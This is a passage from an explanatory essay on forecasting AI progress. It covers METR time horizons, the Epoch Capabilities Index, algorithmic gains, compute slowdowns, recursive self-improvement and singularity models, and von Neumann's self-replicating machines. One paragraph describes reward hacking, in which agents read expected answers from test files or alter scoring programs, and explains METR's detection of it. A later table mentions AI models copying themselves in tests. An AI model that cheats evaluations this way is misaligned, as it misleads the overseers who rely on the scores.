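Some of the growth comes from the compute that models use while they work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tasks differed from METR's, so comparing this figure with a working week gives only a rough measure of how much written reasoning adds, but the gap is very large. Performance without written reasoning has also improved. The same researchers had earlier expected horizons of this kind to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

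### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones solve nearly every question. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that reproduce the actual results as closely as possible. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

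The index has no natural unit, so a model with a 10 percent higher score is not 10 percent more capable. The rate of increase is more informative. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

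Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By this rule of thumb, 14 points a year correspond to a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points to a doubling every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR's own doubling time is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule is based on METR's results.

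Anthropic's version of the index sped up even though its compute did not grow faster than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam is more cautious, pointing out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano traced much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

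### What a time horizon leaves out

A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. Marcus considers this far too low a bar, because unreliability has been the main weakness of such systems. For Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon drops from about 16 hours to 4 when METR requires 80 percent success. These two points fit a simple curve on which halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, from even at 16 hours to two to one at 8 and four to one at 4. On the same curve, the model would reach 95 percent success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 percent on tasks of about 10.

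The last two figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Reliability matters for self-replicating machines because a supply chain that runs without people would need either a success rate well above 80 percent or a dependable way to catch and repair failures.

The upper end of the scale is also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. The confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The longer tasks introduced in November were meant to solve this problem, but they arrived together with the models they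 were used to measure, so Astra's horizon of a working week is less certain than the values for older models.

Some runs succeed by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent may find the expected answer in the test files or alter the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. A few undetected cheats can considerably inflate the measured horizon. Suppose a model seems to complete half of its 16-hour tasks, but one in five of those successes was a cheat. The true success rate is then 40 percent, and on a curve like the one for Mythos, the horizon falls from 16 hours to about 11.

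The hardest question is how well software tasks represent other work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The professionals in its tests start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours and might take an experienced one much less. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace human workers. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and Witkin considers the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative.

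METR's November report partly addresses this criticism because it includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a different check, using internal data on how often coding agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help.

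| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

A rough calculation can convert these rates into horizons if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are very approximate because each curve is based on only two points, and researchers may have assigned harder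 tasks as the agents improved.

Naam also estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 percent success, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. The calculation above supports him on reliability, but at 50 percent success the pace inside OpenAI was close to METR's. Agents there learned to finish many more long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones.

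### How much better methods contribute

Algorithmic progress lets a developer get the same result with less compute. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, isolates this effect because volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. This 33-fold gain over roughly two years amounts to nearly sixfold a year. Progress in large models may be slower, since the volunteers can tune every detail to one small model and one target.

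For language models in general, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods had improved 22,000-fold in a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by current standards, the same decade of progress might bring only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

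*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the compute needed to reach a given time horizon. This measure has the advantage of including reinforcement learning and other training that follows the initial run on text.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | 1.35-fold | 20-fold |
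| Ho's estimate of 2024 | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 280,000-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun | About 6-fold | About 40 million-fold |

Even these differences understate the uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

One reason for the spread is that some inventions help large runs more than small ones. Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.045, a new method has one of 0.05, and both reach the same error with 10¹⁵ FLOP. The new method saves no compute at that size, but the old method would need 13 times as much compute to match what the new one achieves with 10²⁵ FLOP. No single figure can describe the invention's value, because it depends on how much compute its users have.

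*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the algorithmic gains in language models, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels, to the replacement of LSTMs by the Transformer. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and all leading language models now use some form of the Transformer. Most of the remaining gains came from Hoffmann's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This evidence suggests that progress comes in a few large steps and that a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

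*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes another approach, looking for newer models that match an older model's capability with less compute, but it had too little data to determine whether the savings depend on scale. Developers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so a shortage of chips would slow progress from better methods as well as from added compute.

### If compute grows more slowly

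Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to METR's trend in such a shortage. They first compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used nearly the same methods for all sizes. The time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power of 0.454. If methods don't change, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

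Better methods act like additional compute in their model, which gives a simple formula for yearly growth:

horizon growth = (compute growth × algorithmic progress)^0.454

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the horizon grows (5 × 3.5)^0.454, or 3.7-fold, a year. It then doubles every six and a half months, close to METR's original trend. To match the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the product of the two growth rates would have to be about 160. With compute still growing fivefold, methods would have to improve 32-fold a year. That 32-fold figure includes gains from reinforcement learning, longer answers, and the code interpreters and checking tools to which Marcus attributes much of the recent advance. It would also include any error in the exponent.

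Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and that improvements become harder to find over time. Under these assumptions, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If annual growth in both experimental and training compute slows from fivefold to 2.2-fold, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the horizon also halves.

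One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In that forecast, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the compute growth they need comes after the slowdown begins.

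These results depend on assumptions that could make them overstate or understate the effect of slower compute growth. The model leaves out research labour, so it ignores the possibility that AI researchers could improve methods quickly without more compute. Adding human staff to the model changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If returns to compute diminish, as the data from the two model families weakly suggest, week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

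The starting trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, already looks too slow. It implied that AI would complete week-long tasks around 2028, but METR's November measurements indicate that GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. Compute growth did not speed up enough to explain this, so either methods improved faster than the model allows or the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests.

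The next table shows how much the assumption about compute affects the projected date for a time horizon of one working year, which is 50 times longer than a working week. In OpenAI's historical data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the last two rows use the same rate for both. These rows are pessimistic because they assume the slowdown starts immediately. All the dates are for 50 percent success on software tasks.

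| Assumption | Growth of the horizon per year | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's recent trend continues | 10-fold | 1.7 years | 2028 |
| The trend of 2019 to 2025 returns | 3.3-fold | 3.3 years | 2030 |
| Compute grows 1.54-fold a year | 1.54-fold | 9 years | 2036 |
| Compute grows 1.33-fold a year | 1.33-fold | 14 years | 2040 |

Better methods can produce an ability years earlier than expected from the hardware trend when a program can check the results. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said they expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and thought it likely that AI would by then have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics. They mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as something AI might solve within five years. Zvi reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had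 proved it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The largest data centre at the time had about a tenth of the computing capacity needed for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

Additional compute has improved capability much less on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as METR's judgment tasks. The same newsletter described AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing.

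## Whether growth that feeds on itself ends in a singularity

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, progress could accelerate without extra chips, money or staff. This is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. Such growth can die out, continue at a steady pace or accelerate towards infinity, depending on how much each improvement helps the next.

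### Why an exponential curve has no knee

The "knee" where people often say exponential growth turns from slow to fast is an artifact of the chart. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years from 2000. On a chart that ends in 2020, the curve stays in the bottom tenth until 2013 and then seems to take off. On a chart that ends in 2040, the same quantity seems to take off in 2033, and everything before 2020 looks flat. The apparent knee is always about 6.6 years before the right-hand edge, because growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, the curve is a straight line.

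Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. A claim that AI ability is growing exponentially therefore means little without a specified measure. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year. If one point stood for a doubling of capability, the same test results would mean about 16,000-fold growth every year.

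### The feedback equation

A simple equation covers the three possible outcomes:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent e describes the feedback. When A doubles, the percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If e is negative, growth slows as technology advances. If e is positive, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at

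t = 1 ÷ (k × e × A₀^e)

where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ = 1, e = 1 and k = 0.25 a year, this gives four years. The first doubling takes 2 years, the next 1 year, the next 6 months and so on, and although there are infinitely many doublings, their times add up to only 4 years.

The next table uses other values of e, always with a first doubling of two years.

| e | First three doubling times | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
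|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.4 and 1 years | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.1 | 2, 1.9 and 1.7 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 0 | 2, 2 and 2 years | 20 years | Never |
| −0.1 | 2, 2.1 and 2.3 years | 28 years | Never |

The last three rows look almost the same for the first few years, so a forecaster with noisy data could not tell them apart. The dates in the last column assume that e stays constant.

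A well-known argument puts e at 1 for computers. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces it to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes two years of engineering work. Once AI programs running on the faster computers take over that work, they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The doubling times keep halving, so speed reaches infinity four years after the first doubling began.

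A singularity requires faster computers to speed up every part of the work. Suppose that a tenth of the original two-year doubling time, about 2.4 months, goes into building equipment and waiting for deliveries, and that this part never gets shorter. The doubling time then falls towards 2.4 months but never below it. After four years the computers are about 12 times faster instead of infinitely fast, and after six years about 4,000 times faster. Even a small fixed delay therefore prevents a singularity, although growth eventually becomes ten times as fast as it was at the start.

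### The population that should have become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a forecast in Science that the human population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at providing for itself. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

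population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to an e of about 1 in the feedback equation. The formula fit well, with a typical error of 7 percent across nearly two thousand years. The formula's values below are for the middle of each year.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
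| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

For three decades the forecast looked too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* says that population growth departed from the forecast around 2000.

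The formula's failure showed in the growth rate thirty years before it showed in the total population. Population growth peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1964 and then declined, whereas the formula requires it to keep rising. By 2023 the formula required growth of 29 percent a year, but actual growth was 0.9 percent.

*End of the world in 2026?* criticizes the formula for ignoring finite resources. Those limits would eventually have stopped the growth, but birth rates fell long before the world ran out of food or space. For most of history, more people produced more technology, which produced more food, which supported more people. In the twentieth century, families in one country after another had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Technology kept improving, but higher output no longer led to more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive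 Growth from AI Automation*, describe the same transition as the end of the long acceleration in economic growth.

Later researchers have derived new dates from similar data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* finds 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic output, and predicts that the curve will flatten before then. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), such dates can shift considerably with the choice of the last observation. A close fit to past data is weak evidence for the date of a singularity, because the formula depends most on the years for which there is no data yet.

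### The dispute over machine intelligence

AI can feed its own growth only if better systems speed up research and faster research produces better systems. Researchers disagreed about these steps long before they had data on them.

Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated society ran on ever faster computers and everything in it sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice no change. People outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening and might not recognize it as intelligence. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense. But he thinks existing computers are so far below the physical limits that growth could transform the world long before it had to stop. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people decide not to go ahead,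 although he doesn't consider even that very likely.

Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. One of his reasons was that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replied that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. Language models give better evidence than either thought experiment. GPT-6 Astra can do far longer tasks when it writes out its reasoning, so extra thinking does increase ability, at least in a model that training has already made capable.

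Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a special threshold. Human-level intelligence matters for this forecast, though, because a machine that matches human researchers can replace them, and companies can run many copies of it. Limits such as mathematical problems that no computer can solve seem less important. Yampolskiy answers that a machine could become superintelligent without solving them.

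Walsh had a stronger objection, that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns tasks. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but people had made every advance in deep learning methods. Yampolskiy considered this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, though he thought that a system better than people in all fields would also be better at AI research. The objection is now somewhat weaker, because AI agents write and test much of the code that trains their successors.

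The hardest disagreement is about diminishing returns. Walsh imagined a system in which each generation improves half as much as the one before. Its ability can never more than double, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 2. Yampolskiy replied that returns can diminish and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is correct, but that series needs 12,367 terms to exceed 10. At one generation a month, the system would take about a thousand years to become ten times as capable. Yampolskiy's example shows that diminishing returns don't have to impose a fixed ceiling, but a runaway would also require the generations to get much shorter or the improvements to stop shrinking.

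The philosopher David Thorstad made a fuller case against a runaway in his 2024 article *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that it is extraordinary to claim intelligence will grow at a sustained, accelerating rate, and that defenders of this claim had given too little evidence for it. He expected growth to slow because good ideas get harder to find, because the slowest step in a process limits the whole, and because physical resources run out. He also pointed out that enormous increases in computing power have usually brought only steady, roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

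The argument from linear gains depends partly on how progress is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of winning against a given opponent by ten. The other objections rule out runaway growth only if the effects they describe outweigh the feedback.

Erdil and Besiroglu did that calculation for the economy as a whole. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that doubling research effort eventually makes the American economy about 25 percent more productive (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25). Today, doubling machines without adding workers raises output by only about 23 percent. Doubling both machines and research therefore raises output about 1.5-fold, which is too little to support another doubling, so growth slows unless the population grows. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would roughly double output, and doubling research as well would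 raise it 2.5-fold. Each round of investment would then produce enough output to support a larger one, and growth would be hyperbolic even though ideas were getting harder to find.

This calculation answers Thorstad's point about ideas better than his point about bottlenecks, because it assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50 percent chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous record in a single year.

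### Nordhaus's economic tests

A singularity that affected the whole economy should leave traces in economic statistics, and *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) looks for them. In Nordhaus's model, labour is constant and technical progress makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth still accelerates, because businesses keep replacing workers with information capital such as computers and software.

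The result depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with information capital. Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. If information capital becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, businesses then use about 18 times as much of it per worker (10^1.25) and spend 1.8 times as much on it relative to wages. Capital gradually comes to account for almost all of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.8, businesses would use only about six times as much information capital per worker, and its share of spending would keep falling as it got cheaper.

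Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data. Four of the six had the wrong sign, according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about Nordhaus's paper, reports that productivity growth was slowing down, when the model predicted it would speed up. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* adds that the price of investment goods was not falling faster and faster relative to wages, and that the capital stock was not rising rapidly relative to output.

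Two tests did point towards a singularity. Capital's share of national income was rising modestly, and information assets were a growing part of the capital stock, though still only 6 or 7 percent. At those rates the singularity would be many decades away. According to the forum post, Nordhaus concluded that it would not happen before 2100.

The data predate today's AI agents, but newer figures are similar. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives found that nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

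AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so the tests would not detect an acceleration there until it had spread more widely. They also could not identify a mathematical singularity, because Nordhaus does not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that merely keeps accelerating, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) observes.

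### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the feedback inside AI research directly. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up while human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. In the feedback equation, this means e is above zero. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee such an acceleration, because machines can also run into diminishing returns.

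Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithmic efficiency doubles, so developers need half as much compute for the same result. By the historical relationship between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, new models then score about 4.5 points higher.
2. The better models help with research. Each point raises the effective research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
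3. The extra research improves algorithms again. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the economists assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The acceleration sustains itself if the third step at least matches the doubling that started the loop. This requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, to see how near AI developers are to this threshold. Early in that period, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, though the economists think the engineers probably overestimated. A METR survey of technical workers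 found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

At 9 percent a point, a doubling of efficiency leads to a little over half of another doubling, then about a third, then less than a fifth, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings including the first. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of each outside improvement, but it stops when the outside improvements stop.

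Other plausible inputs change the conclusion. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, across all stages of training, improves tenfold a year. If research effort still grows only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, below the engineers' estimate of 9 percent. If research effort has also been growing tenfold, the threshold returns to 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well have grown faster than the calculation assumes. METR, in a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration very loose and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

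Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which benefit from appearing to lead:

| Measure | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Anthropic | 80 percent, up from less than 5 percent before Claude Code |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| AI research decisions where Claude did better than people | Anthropic | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models of 2025 |
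| Share of research compute used by coding agents | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by way of *RSI Is the New AGI*, and Cunningham and colleagues relay the others. None of them measures how much faster AI improves. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and the eightfold rise in code is twice the productivity gain the engineers reported for themselves. OpenAI's figure describes what the company spends on agents rather than what it gets from them. That figure is a share, which can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have been at most 1 percent before the 100-fold increase, and another such increase is almost certainly impossible.

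People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. Total compute falls by only about half, because the other stage hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI helps most with problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. For the same reason, an acceleration might stay confined to software and mathematics for some time.

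In August 2025 METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that progress in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His prediction concerns automation, so it could come true without self-sustaining acceleration.

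### A large but finite acceleration

Whether growth becomes infinite matters less than the attention it receives would suggest. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The first change made growth roughly 280 times faster, and the second made it roughly 60 times faster. Both changed nearly everything about how people live, though neither made anything infinite. Another 60-fold speedup would make the economy double every three months.

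An acceleration far short of a singularity would still upset a forecast for 2040. If methods improve threefold a year, tripling the growth rate would make them improve 27-fold a year, and ten years of algorithmic progress would take a little over three. Software for running factories that was ten years away could then arrive almost seven years early, even if the acceleration ended without a singularity.

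Fast progress alone would not show that such an acceleration had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like an epidemic's. Improvements amplify themselves when this number is above 1. It can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The faster rise in Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 is therefore only suggestive.

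The clearest sign would be algorithmic efficiency that improved faster and faster at a company whose staff and compute had stopped growing. No leading developer is in that position, so outsiders need data that separate the causes. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A randomized trial that gave some research teams the newest model and others the previous one would be even better. A gain of more than about 15 percent for each point between the models would be strong evidence, especially if it held for several generations.

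The acceleration would affect self-replicating machines only if it also sped up physical production. Even if an AI system designed a better chip in an afternoon, a factory would still have to make it, and new chip factories take years to build. Shorter construction times for factories and power plants would be evidence that physical production had sped up, but shorter doubling times on software tasks would not.

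## What full self-replication requires and how much of it exists

A self-replicating industry would have to copy its chip factory, the mines, refineries, power stations and machine shops that supply the factory, and everything that supplies those. A mathematician worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the 1940s, but no one has solved the engineering.

### Von Neumann's design

People have often argued that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another objection to self-replication is that a machine that copies itself seems to need a full description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

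John von Neumann, who also gave his name to the standard layout of computers, answered both objections with a design in four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first passes the description to the constructor, which follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description without following it. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches that machine on.

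There is no endless series because the description covers only the three machines, not itself. Similarly, a company could open a second workshop using a manual that explains how to build everything in the first, including the photocopier. The manual doesn't have to explain how to make another manual, because the staff can photocopy it. Cells also use their DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann described this double use before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

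Von Neumann's first model of a self-replicating machine was a robot adrift in a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how the robot picks up a part, checks whether its tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts until it has built a duplicate. Von Neumann found this too informal to persuade a determined sceptic, so he moved the machine onto an endless grid of squares, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam had suggested. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He could prove that a pattern of squares on this grid can build a copy of itself.

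Nobody ran a complete version of John von Neumann's self-replicating machine until long after his death. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published one in 1995, using a grid with slightly different rules from his. Their machine occupies 6,329 squares and its description another 145,315, and copying itself once takes 63 billion steps. At a thousand steps per second, the first copy would have taken two years. An ordinary computer with better software can now finish the copy in minutes.

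The proof removes the logical objections, but the grid leaves out nearly everything that makes manufacturing hard. Its squares have no weight, never wear out, and change state without using energy. The floating robot also has an easier task than a real one would, because someone has already made every part it needs.

Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could make the problem of self-replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath's NASA volume gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The first robot has "reproduced", but almost all the work of making the second was done elsewhere. Judging a claim of self-replication therefore requires knowing what the surroundings supply.

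### What closure means

A factory's closure, the share of its needs that it supplies itself, can be high in some respects and low in others:

- Materials: can it extract and refine every substance it consists of?
- Parts: can it make every component, and every tool that makes the components?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form, for all of this?
- Information: can it plan, control, inspect and repair everything without outside instructions?

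The factory has to make every part in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A machine shop that can produce one ball bearing a week has closure for bearings in one sense, but if a new robot needs 200 of them, the bearings alone take nearly four years.

Parts are difficult because each one brings in others. A gear needs a gear-cutting machine, which has its own motor, cutting tools and controls. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that standard parts are therefore essential, since the parts list grows exponentially with the number of unique parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give a simple condition for the list to end. Let r be the average number of new kinds of part that a designer has to add in order to make one kind already on the list. If r is below 1, the total is

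kinds of part = original kinds ÷ (1 − r)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if r is 0.5, with 10,000 if r is 0.9 and with 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know the list can end because the existing economy produces all the machines it uses to make other machines, but nobody knows how small a complete set could be.

Similarly, the last few percent of materials are the hardest to supply. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery, and the figure depends on the rarest element the machinery needs.

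| Composition of the machinery | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram, for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |
| Average American use of minerals in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,000 tons |
| American industry, 1972 to 1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,000 tons |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery are enough for more than 90 percent closure, so a designer can avoid most of the digging by using fewer elements or importing the rare ones. The calculation covers only whether enough of each element is present, not whether the factory could turn them into a working motor or chip.

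### Four tests of self-replication

Claims that machines can copy themselves refer to very different achievements. The table orders these achievements by how much people and the existing economy still have to provide.

| What happens | What comes from outside | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies itself onto existing computers | The computers, their power and the network | AI models in controlled tests |
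| Robots assemble robots from supplied parts | All the parts and materials | Laboratory cubes, robot factories |
| Machines make most of their parts but import chips | Chips, other difficult parts and often human labour | RepRap, in part; NASA's lunar factory, on paper |
| A whole industry makes everything, chips included, without human labour | Raw materials in the ground, and sunlight or fuel | None |

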